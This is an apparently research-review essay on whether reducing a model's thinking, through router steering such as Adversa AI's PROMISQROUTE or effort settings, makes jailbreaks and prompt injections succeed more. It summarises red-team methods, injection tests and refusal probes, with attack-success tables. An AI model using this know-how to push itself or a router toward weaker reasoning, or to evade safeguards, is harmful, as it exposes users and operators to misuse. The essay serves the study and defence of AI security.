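The best-known claim that outsiders could steer a commercial router comes from a security vendor. Adversa AI's *PROMISQROUTE*, published on August 19, 2025, described how a few ordinary words in front of a request could make ChatGPT send it to a weaker model, on which old jailbreaks worked again. (The name is an acronym for the alleged vulnerability.)

Adversa AI's main demonstration compared individual attempts. GPT-5 with its default routing refused a complex jailbreak. After the testers added a preface that made the request seem undemanding, ChatGPT complied almost at once. When they manually selected the Thinking version, it refused after nearly a minute. Adversa AI took the speed of the successful reply as proof that a much smaller model had written it.

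The testers gave no success rates and didn't say how often they had repeated each attempt. They also couldn't see which model had replied. In an earlier trial, they asked for GPT-4o by name and got the forbidden answer, but they acknowledged that a smaller version of GPT-5 might have produced it instead.

Several other explanations fit what Adversa AI saw. The same model may have thought less, which would also produce a fast reply. The preface may have made the jailbreak more persuasive, regardless of routing. The result may also have been luck. Adversa AI first suspected the router because GPT-5 sometimes refused a prompt and sometimes complied, which seemed too much variation for a deterministic model. But chatbots normally choose their tokens partly at random, so a single model can do both. Repeating each version of the prompt a hundred times would have tested whether luck explained the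 result. Telling the remaining explanations apart would have required OpenAI's logs.

Others gave the claim more weight than its evidence supported. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* reported it as a discovery, with an explanation from Adversa AI's chief executive but no independent test. Zhang and colleagues then cited the episode as a real-world example of the problem they were studying, along with an estimate that routing saved OpenAI $1.86 billion a year. Adversa AI had warned that its figures on the router's economics were very rough and should not be taken as ground truth.

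Still, the basic idea is quite plausible. OpenAI had designed the router to respond to what users said they wanted, so it would probably respond to requests for less thinking, not just more.

### What RerouteGuard measured

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such attacks, though not on GPT-5. They used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B, a much less capable open model, as the weak one. Each attack added text, called a trigger, before the request. The attacker could aim to raise the operator's costs by sending easy requests to the strong model, to worsen answers by sending hard requests to the weak one, or to get harmful requests to the model less likely to refuse them.

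For the last of these, they took 50 harmful questions and asked each one directly and through four existing jailbreak methods, making 250 prompts. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. The researchers set α so that, without an attack, about half of the prompts would go to each model. The table shows how often the whole system gave a harmful answer without a trigger, with triggers from an attacker who could see the router's scores, and with triggers from one who couldn't.

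| Router | No trigger | Attacker sees scores | Attacker sees no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Model–request scoring | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similar past requests | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

The attack worked best on the scoring router, one of the four routers, where an attacker who could see the scores redirected 92.4% of the prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o. It was less effective on the other three, and on the language-model router some triggers had a slight opposite effect.

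The published figures also allow a check that was impossible in OpenAI's "think less" experiment, where wording and thinking changed together. If a trigger does nothing except change which model answers, the rate of harmful answers should be

0.76w + 0.104(1 − w)

where w is the share of prompts that reach the weak model. On the scoring router w rose to 0.962, which gives 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The same formula comes within four percentage points of every figure in the table. So the wording of the triggers contributed little or nothing of its own, and the choice of model accounted for nearly all of the harm. Reduced thinking accounted for none of it, because neither GPT-4o nor Mixtral is a reasoning model.

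Attackers generally found it harder to send requests down to the weak model than up to the strong one. On the school maths problems, attackers who could see the scores succeeded with 86–99% of requests when pushing up. When pushing down, they succeeded with 71–95% on three routers and only 10% on the language-model router. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any extra text, especially strange text, makes a request look more complicated. On a set of multiple-choice questions, triggers designed to send more requests to the weak model instead reduced its share from 50% to 32.5%.

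Where triggers did push requests down to the weaker model, a small change in the router's estimate was sometimes enough. On the router that looks up similar requests, triggers lowered the estimated probability by less than one percentage point on average, yet they redirected 71% of the maths problems that would have gone to the strong model. Most of that router's estimates evidently lie close to the threshold.

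An outsider attacking ChatGPT would see no scores, so the last column of the table is the closest match. Even that column may overstate such an attacker's success. The researchers wrote those triggers using example requests they had sorted with the same four routers they later attacked, while a real outsider would have to use substitutes.

The paper's defence, also called RerouteGuard, is a small classifier that screens requests before they reach the router. It compares each new request with four known harmless ones, predicts whether each pair belongs together, and takes a majority vote. It separated triggered requests from normal ones with at least 99% accuracy on all the main tests, and took about 0.009 seconds per request. On 11,421 complicated requests, which are easier to confuse with attacks, accuracy was 96%. In another test, attackers adapted their triggers to evade the detector.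 Those who could see only its scores failed completely, while those with full access to its internals still succeeded 26–32% of the time.

The accuracy figures are limited evidence that the detector would catch "think less" attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained it on simple requests with triggers in front, and they tested how well it stops attacks only on attempts to reach the *stronger* model. Their triggers were also fairly conspicuous, either garbled strings or readable passages averaging around 250 characters. The preface in Adversa AI's example was ordinary conversational English of the sort impatient people type every day, so a detector that caught it would probably flag many of their messages too.

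### What happened to ChatGPT's router

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic routing that Adversa AI said it had exploited, reportedly for reasons that had little to do with security. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that on December 11, 2025, OpenAI announced it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT" for users on the Free and Go plans. Those users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning manually.

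The Decoder, drawing on a report in WIRED, wrote that the router had sent more people to slow reasoning models, which was expensive. A source said the waiting had reduced the number of daily users. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI cited feedback that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

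The router was increasing thinking overall, but most free users still weren't using a reasoning model, so an attacker who steered a typical free request away from one would usually have changed nothing. Removing the router probably cut more thinking than any attack on it had. It also ended a safety feature that sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

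Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI retired the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, so nobody can now repeat Adversa AI's test there. On March 17, OpenAI made automatic switching an option in the model picker's configuration menu, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still included instructions for turning it on or off. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro users worldwide, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety purposes.

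Whether Instant can add reasoning by itself now depends on the workplace plan. On Enterprise and Edu, it no longer moves up to a higher thinking level automatically, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Some older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance features. On Business accounts, ChatGPT can still add reasoning while Instant is selected, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting that controls this. On those accounts, wording that makes a request look too simple to need extra reasoning might still reduce how much it gets.

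For most other users, choosing less thinking no longer means choosing a different model. When a subscriber selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High. Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna whether or not they press Think. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of reduced thinking in ChatGPT than it was in August 2025, provided that testers stay within their usage limits. OpenAI notes that a subscriber who runs out of Thinking messages may be moved to another available model, which would again mix the effect of less thinking with that of a different model.

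## Whether less thinking makes a model easier to attack

The second premise is that attacks succeed more often when a model thinks less. Researchers can test this without a "think less" prompt by setting the amount of thinking themselves, running the same attack at each setting and counting the successes. The results depend heavily on what the attacker wants. Extra thinking clearly helps a model follow an explicit rule about which text to ignore, but it helps less reliably when the model has to judge whether a request is harmful.

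### Ignoring planted instructions

The clearest results come from the maths tests by Zaremba and colleagues, in which the model had to ignore everything inside a marked span. In the standard many-shot attack, adding examples to the span raised the attack success rate, but for any fixed number of examples, the rate fell towards zero as the model used more compute for thinking. More thinking also made soft tokens, which need direct access to a model's internals, less effective on nearly all the tasks. The models did worst when the user's problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

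A second test was closer to what a real agent does. The researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page containing the answer, but planted instructions in the page to reply "COMPROMISED" instead. Repeating the instruction made the attack stronger, but more thinking cut its success rate to zero in most settings. The same happened when the model received a series of web results with the planted text in the last one. This is encouraging, although an order to output a strange word is fairly easy to recognise as unrelated to the question, and a planted recommendation for a particular hotel would be harder to spot.

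Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their prompt injection test gave each model a main instruction and some data with an unrelated instruction hidden in it. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 thinking tokens, and about 75% of the time with 16,000. They also tested prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make the model reveal a secret key from its system prompt. QwQ-32B's robustness on that test rose from around 60% to 80%.

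Wu and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to their prompts, in which they explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. A longer reasoning budget gave a model more opportunity to recall and apply that rule. These figures are based only on the final answer, and the trend reverses if an attacker can also read or exploit the reasoning.

### What a forced short budget would be worth

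The QwQ-32B figures give a rough idea of what an attacker could gain by cutting the model's thinking. In terms of attack success, they are about 65% at 100 tokens and 25% at 16,000. Suppose the attacker manages to force the short budget on a share p of requests, and the model uses the long budget on the rest. The overall success rate is then

0.65p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.40p

If the attacker can cut the model's reasoning short on half of requests, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. Each additional percentage point of requests adds 0.4 percentage points to the success rate.

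This calculation assumes that a failed attempt to shorten the thinking leaves the full 16,000 tokens, and that a successful one has the same effect as budget forcing. It also assumes that the wording of the attempt neither helps nor hurts the injection. If that wording made the model more likely to detect the injection, the true figure would be lower.

The least obvious assumption is that the requests whose thinking an attacker can shorten are as vulnerable as the others. Suppose each injection either works or fails consistently at a given budget, and any that works at 16,000 tokens also works at 100. Then 25% of injections work at both budgets, 35% fail at both, and 40% work only at 100 tokens. The overall success rate is 65% if the half that the attacker can shorten includes all of that 40%, and stays at 25% if it includes none of them. The 45% estimate is the middle of that range, and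 nobody seems to have measured where a real attack would fall within it.

### Agents and attackers who adapt

Agents face more varied attacks than the hidden instructions that Wu and colleagues studied. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) collected 194,331 attacks from players of an online game who tried to subvert ten fictional agents, including a travel planner reading a malicious website and a legal assistant with access to confidential documents. The researchers ran the 210 strongest attacks five times against each of 34 models. For models whose reasoning could be switched off, they compared no reasoning with a reasoning budget of 2,048 tokens or medium reasoning effort.

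Reasoning made most of these models more secure. The exceptions were two of the smallest, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which became less secure. This happened to GPT-5 nano even though it averaged 3,656 thinking tokens per request, more than any other model whose provider reported a count. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that a model must be a certain size before reasoning improves its security.

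Replaying a fixed set of attacks is a good way to isolate the effect of thinking, but a real attacker can change tactics after each failure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which drew on a large public competition, found much less benefit from thinking. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. The two studies' results may differ partly because competitors adapted to the model they were attacking, though the models and tasks differed too.

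*Climbing the Hill* (2026) also found a modest effect. An automated attacker's prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra in 19.4% of single attempts at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. An attacker who could push half of all high-effort requests down to low would raise the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, half the gap between low and high.

The choice of model can matter far more than that. In another public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempted attacks on agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reported success rates from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. Model family and training method explained robustness better than general capability did.

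### Harmful requests

For jailbreaks, the evidence is mixed.

Zaremba and colleagues found that models' scores on one standard jailbreak benchmark improved almost steadily as the models thought more. They combined 60 requests that broke OpenAI's content policies with 35 known jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, social media and research papers. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of the model's responses, which is roughly what an attacker would get by knowing in advance which jailbreaks work best.

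Extra thinking showed no such benefit against other attacks on similar requests. A many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers reworded the requests, its success rate rose to as much as 25%, and extra thinking did not appear to help. They also built an automated attacker that could revise its prompt up to 25 times, and it found a successful wording within a few attempts at every level of compute.

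Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 human red-teamers to attack o1-preview at five levels of requested compute. They tried to get erotic or extremist content, or help with illegal acts or self-harm. The red-teamers didn't know which level they were attacking, and the researchers randomised the order and rotated people between batches. For each level, the red-teamers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts. The researchers then tried each of those prompts on the other four levels.

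| Requested compute | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of thinking as at the lowest. This is some of the best evidence that less thinking makes jailbreaking easier, because skilled people were free to adapt their attacks and expert human judges assessed the results. But the test was small. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, an average based on 20 successes would have a standard error of roughly 2 attempts at level 1 and 5 at level 5. The gap between the lowest and highest levels is then about twice its standard error, and the differences among the middle three levels could easily be due to chance.

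The success rates of prompts from other levels are weaker evidence than they seem, because each level was tested on a different set of prompts. Level 1 was tested on 80 prompts that had already beaten the model at higher levels. Level 5 was tested on 80 from lower levels, including 20 that had only needed to beat the weakest setting. A set that includes those 20 might transfer less well even if compute made no difference to how the model handled a given prompt. Running all 100 prompts at every level would not fully solve this, since each prompt is already known to work at the level where it was found. A fairer test would use prompts that attackers had found on a different model.

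Wu and colleagues found that the thinking budget barely changed how often their open models refused plainly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark covering 45 categories such as personal insults and malware. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether its budget was 100 tokens or 16,000. This may be because models often commit to refusing or complying very early, which *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found in several open model families.

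Turning thinking off can even make a model safer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries, with thinking off and on, and used an automatic judge to rate the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

A "think less" attack would have made these models safer. But *SafeRBench* (2025), which tested the same model family with different requests and measures, found that thinking made the mid-sized models safer. Thinking increased risk only in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion). So whether thinking makes a model more or less safe on harmful requests can depend on the benchmark.

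### Why clear rules benefit more

Zaremba and colleagues explain the difference by separating a rule from its application. They list four requirements for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must tell apart the parts of its input, such as instructions and data. A rule must cover the case, the model must know that rule, and it must apply the rule correctly to an input unlike those in its training. In their experiments, extra thinking helped with the last of these. They compare the model to a judge, who may reach better verdicts with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

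In the maths tests, the rule was a single sentence in the prompt, and every problem had one right answer. A model inclined to answer 42 could check that answer against the rule. Content policies rarely settle a case so clearly. Many requests concern information with both harmful and legitimate uses. Rewording a request may also remove every sign of harmful intent, and a model can't recover that intent by thinking longer.

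In one of the paper's examples, the model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught. When asked how people had managed it in the past, it described in general terms practices such as copying text without citation, and remarked on detection. The automatic grader counted this answer as a failure, but Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it. If the model thought for longer and gave the same reasonable answer, its measured robustness would not improve.

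So part of the flat result for harmful requests may be a measurement problem. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the automated attacker's success to a mismatch between the benchmark's grader and the model's policies rather than to a failure of robustness. Such a mismatch could also explain why their StrongREJECT result was better, since they had first removed the requests in that benchmark that didn't violate OpenAI's policies.

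Wu and colleagues offer ambiguity as one plausible interpretation of their result, but it is less convincing here because some requests in their benchmark, such as how to rob a bank, are not very ambiguous. A plain request also contains no trick for the model to see through. More thinking adds nothing if the model recognises the harm immediately, and it may not help if training never taught the model to refuse that kind of request.

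Thinking should therefore matter more when a request is clearly harmful but the harm is hard to notice. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They used harmful requests whose purpose the model could recognize only by combining information from different parts of its input. In its standard configuration, gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses to at least 98% of the same requests when they were stated outright. The table shows the share of safe responses when the model had to infer the purpose, with and without a long document around the relevant information.

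| Effort setting | No surrounding text | 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

With the long prompts, moving from high effort to low would raise the attack success rate from 37% to 88%. That is a larger change than in the QwQ-32B injection test, and real products use this kind of effort setting. With the short prompts, medium effort was almost as safe as high, and only low effort was much less safe.

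Fu and colleagues also examined the reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, using documents of 16,000 tokens. At low effort, its reasoning averaged 311 characters, and in 72.7% of cases it worked out what the request was for and complied without recognising it as harmful. At high effort, its reasoning averaged 3,884 characters and this happened in 13.0% of cases. The share of cases in which it gave a warning but still complied fell from 20.3% to 10.0%. The model evidently needed very little reasoning to piece the request together, but more to recognise that it was harmful.

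Fu and colleagues point out that the effort setting may also affect a model's style and its tendency to correct itself, so reasoning length may not be the only cause of these results. They tested the effort setting only on the gpt-oss models. They also counted a response as safe unless it fully achieved the harmful goal.

A clear rule also won't help a model that misperceives its input. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked at images slightly altered to make a model misidentify them. They note that such images fooled OpenAI's o1 vision model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest compute shown. They hypothesize that extra compute helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data.

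To test this, they compared an ordinary vision model with versions trained to withstand altered images. In one case they gave a model and its hardened version 2,048 tokens to identify a photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The hardened model mentioned the snout 28 times and got the answer right. The ordinary model mentioned it four times, said it was absent and got the answer wrong. Its reasoning had elaborated on a mistaken view of the picture. An attacker with images like these would gain little by shortening the thinking, because long thinking was already a poor defence.

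### Why attack success can first rise

An attack's success rate can rise with more thinking before it falls. In Zaremba and colleagues' maths tests, the times-seven attack failed at the lowest levels of compute. Its success rate rose as compute increased, then declined towards zero.

An attack succeeds only if the model goes along with it and carries out the attacker's task correctly. Thinking makes the model less likely to go along but more likely to do the task correctly. The success rate is the product of these two probabilities, as in this example with invented figures.

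| Thinking tokens | Goes along with the attack | Can then do the task | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 500 | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 99% | 5% |

An attacker would want to cut this model's thinking from 5,000 tokens to 500, but not to 50, which would lose most of the advantage. An attacker who only wanted the answer 42 could cut it to 50 without that loss. The same should apply to misuse. With almost no thinking, a model may readily agree to help with a complicated piece of harmful work but then do it badly.

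The amount of reasoning at which attack success peaks will vary with the task and the model. In Fu and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b could already piece together the harmful requests at low effort, and its responses were least safe at that setting, so any peak in attack success must have been at low effort or below.

### Ordinary mistakes

If a model makes more mistakes when it thinks less, an attacker might only need to shorten its thinking to make it miss the insurance policy in a shopping basket or misread a condition in a contract. The attacker may not need to plant a false answer or request anything forbidden. Tests of ordinary accuracy are therefore relevant too, even though they involve no attack.

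*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The strictest score is the share of groups in which a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 out of 16. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored as follows:

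| Effort setting | Average thinking tokens | Single answers correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 55.0% | 8.0% |
| Low | 1,000 | 81.3% | 36.6% |
| High | 3,473 | 83.8% | 44.7% |

Low effort recovered 78% of the gain in the strict score with less than a third of the thinking tokens. An attacker who moved this model from high effort to low would reduce its accuracy on a single answer by only 2.5 percentage points. Moving it from low to minimal would reduce accuracy by another 26.3 points.

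The strict score is more relevant to an agent that must get many small steps right. If a model were right 83.8% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% at high effort because its errors clustered on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had already failed, so the scores don't estimate everyday error rates.

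Newer models' scores drop by very different amounts at low effort. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92.4% at extra-high effort to 74.3% at low, and its average thinking fell from 204 tokens to 14. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 67.6% at its maximum setting to 35.3% at low. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same at low effort as at extra-high, but it used 787 thinking tokens per question at low. The "low" setting is therefore a poor guide to how little a model thinks, and an attacker who could select it would gain a lot on some models and little or nothing on others.

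The effect of less thinking also depends on the kind of question. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon from high effort to low cut its strict score on mathematical and rule-based tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Extra thinking helps a model catch mistakes in a procedure but does little to help when it has misread an image.

Some mistakes of judgement also persist at every effort level. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high, which is not a statistically significant difference. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if there was nothing to fix, raised the figure to 88.5%. As in the security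 tests, a clear rule made a large difference, and extra thinking did little without one.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a similar weakness in how models judge evidence. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B gave about as much weight to sources with specious numbers as to sources with a plausible method, whether thinking was on or off. An attacker doesn't need to shorten a model's thinking to exploit a weakness like this.

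## How much of a safety decision is made during thinking

Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-preview and o1-mini often resisted attacks better when they thought for longer, but we can't tell from success rates alone what the thinking contributed. Cutting a model's reasoning short should change little if the model decides whether to refuse while it reads the prompt. But if it decides by reasoning, the cut could remove the step that would have led to a refusal. OpenAI trained its models to decide by reasoning, and other researchers have since tested whether reasoning models do so.

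### Training a model to recall its rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the method behind the company's o-series reasoning models. Under earlier methods, developers used written safety rules to decide which answers to reward, but the model never saw the rules and had to infer them from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
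2. It adds the relevant safety rules to a set of prompts and has a model answer them, so that the reasoning refers to the rules. Another model, which can also see the rules, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts.
3. It fine-tunes the reasoning model on these examples. The prompts no longer contain the rules, so the model has to learn what they say.
4. It applies reinforcement learning, with a scoring model that checks answers against the rules.

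OpenAI illustrates the result with an abridged transcript from o1. A user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for an adult website without the police tracing them. The user also tells the model to respond without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user wants to avoid the police, and considers OpenAI's policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then wavers over how to follow the user's instruction, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. Cutting the reasoning short early would remove more of these steps than cutting it late.

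| Reasoning stops after | What the model has so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Scrambled letters | The meaning of the request |
| Decoding | The request in plain words | Any judgement of it |
| Noting the purpose | A reason for suspicion | The rule that covers the case |
| Recalling the rule | Grounds for refusing | A choice between the rule and the user's instruction |

Cutting the reasoning short before the model has decoded the request might not help an attacker, because the model may be unable to answer. A cut just after decoding seems more dangerous, because the model could then answer but hasn't yet reasoned about whether it should.

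Cutting the reasoning short would not undo all of the safety training. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on the refusals as well as the reasoning before them, so it may refuse familiar requests without recalling any rule. A reader also can't tell from the transcript whether the refusal depended on the written steps. OpenAI reported that o1 did better than GPT-4o at refusing jailbreaks and at accepting harmless requests, but the two models differ in many ways besides deliberation.

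A model trained with this method can also answer the same harmful prompt safely on some tries and unsafely on others. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the method to train smaller models on reasoning from larger ones, then sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try drew safe answers more than half the time. The outcome for those prompts depended partly on chance during generation, though the test doesn't separate chance in the reasoning from chance in the answer.

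### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues argued that reasoning models largely commit to refusing or complying before their visible reasoning starts, and that the reasoning mostly follows from that commitment. This challenges the idea that the models deliberate about safety. They based this early-commitment account on three experiments with four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b.

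In the first experiment, Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict whether a model's final answer would be a refusal. The probe's input was the model's hidden representation at the first thinking token, which is the long list of numbers the model computes when it processes that token and uses to predict the next one. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them written in the style of jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sounded harmful. They scored the probe only on prompts left out of its training.

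They measured the probe's success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model refused than to a randomly chosen one that it answered. If two refused prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answered prompts score 0.6 and 0.1, the refused prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

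The probes reached 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model, and 0.90 to 0.97 when Ri and colleagues pooled the harmful and harmless prompts. A control probe that was given only the first word of the reasoning, without the model's activations, did little better than guessing. Probes placed along the prompt found a signal that was weak through most of it and rose sharply near the end, just before the model begins to write.

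A high AUROC shows that the hidden representation contains information that predicts the outcome, but not that the model uses that information or that the reasoning has no effect. An outcome may be predictable before the reasoning starts and still depend on that reasoning, so cutting it short could change the outcome.

The probe may also have detected apparent harm rather than a decision. A prompt that looks harmful is more likely to be refused, so a probe that recognised only apparent harm would still score well, especially on the pooled prompts. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found that a medical model can recognise an unsafe request without refusing it. Signs of concern appeared while the model was still reading 11 of 14 requests that it went on to refuse, and in none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it began to answer. When the model complied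 with an unsafe request, the same concern was present but no refusal formed. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to equate recognition with refusal.

To test whether the information a probe finds helps cause a choice, researchers can change the model's internal activations and see whether the choice changes, a technique called steering. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model would use a software tool. Probes could predict this choice before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9. Steering along the direction that separated the two options reversed up to 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test, while steering in an unrelated direction reversed none. The model often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it. These results suggest that the information a probe finds can be part of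 the cause. But the steering continued while the model reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice was complete before the first word.

How well a probe predicts a model's answer also depends on the question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models before they reasoned about yes-or-no questions. On spotting anachronisms, where reasoning helped little on average, every probe scored at least 0.98. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65% of the deduction questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. If safety decisions work similarly, models should commit early most strongly on requests that need little reasoning.

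### Cutting the reasoning and removing it

Ri and colleagues' second experiment tested how soon the outcome settles once reasoning starts. For each prompt they generated eight reasoning traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of those eight that refuse, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

continuation variance = 4q(1 − q)

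averaged over all the traces. Eight matching responses give 0, an even split gives 1, and a split of seven to one gives 0.44. At the 20% cut the average was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues concluded that the later reasoning mostly completes what the opening began.

The result is weaker evidence that thinking doesn't matter than it sounds, because a model could recognise the harm, recall the rule and settle on a refusal within the first fifth of a long trace. An average of 0.2 could also mean that nearly every trace leans about 95 to 5, or that roughly a fifth of them are completely undecided while the rest are settled. An attacker would care mostly about the undecided ones.

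It is also unclear whether the models kept reasoning after the cut or answered immediately. The paper uses the word "continuations", but it describes sampling final responses from each shortened trace. If the models answered immediately, low variance shows only that their answers were consistent at that point. A model that complied eight times out of eight at the 20% cut and refused eight times out of eight with its full reasoning would have zero variance at both points, even though the later reasoning reversed the outcome.

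The refusal rates, which Ri and colleagues also report, are therefore more informative. When the researchers forced an answer at different points in the reasoning, three of the models tended to comply with harmful requests more often after more thinking, while gpt-oss-20b tended to comply less often. Making the models think beyond their natural stopping point changed little.

In the third experiment, they compared answers with thinking on and off. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by what most of the answers did. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70–97% of prompts had the same label in both modes. Where thinking changed the outcome, it never reduced both wrong refusals and harmful answers. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, which meant fewer wrong refusals but more harmful answers. Thinking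 had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, the exception, with deliberative alignment, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes. Of the four models, it is therefore the one that thinking should protect against harmful requests. Thinking did protect it, but it also made the model refuse more harmless ones. One model isn't enough to show that this training made the difference, but the result is a reason not to extend the other three models' results to OpenAI's products.

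A majority label also misses some changes in risk. If removing the thinking raised the share of harmful answers to a prompt from 10% to 40%, most answers would still be refusals and the label would stay the same, but each attempt would be four times as likely to produce a harmful answer. Ri and colleagues checked for this by counting shifts of any size and by averaging them. The overall pattern was the same, with a mild exception for Phi-4-Reasoning.

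They also looked for deliberation in the text by having three commercial language models label each sentence of reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Only 15–34% of traces ever changed direction, and 71–92% of those changes had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. Most came when the outcome was already at least 95% certain. When a change did have a significant effect, it was nearly always in the direction the text suggested. Real deliberation therefore did occur in these models, but rarely.

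In other work, the reasoning mattered more. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, used steering to push an 8-billion-parameter model towards complying with 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The steered model complied with 39% of them when they kept its original reasoning and 70% when they removed it, so the written reasoning evidently helped sustain its refusals. They don't report a run that removed the reasoning without steering, which would have been much closer to a "think less" attack.

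Some models also seem to change their decision late in their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track the intention to refuse through the reasoning of several models. In those with poor safety scores, the intention dropped sharply at the end of the thinking, while better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Stopping the reasoning before the drop might preserve the refusal. But if ending the reasoning causes the drop, stopping early would only make it happen sooner.

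### When agents decide to follow a planted instruction

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about prompt injection in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* and got a different answer. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle banking, workplace messages, office tasks and travel.

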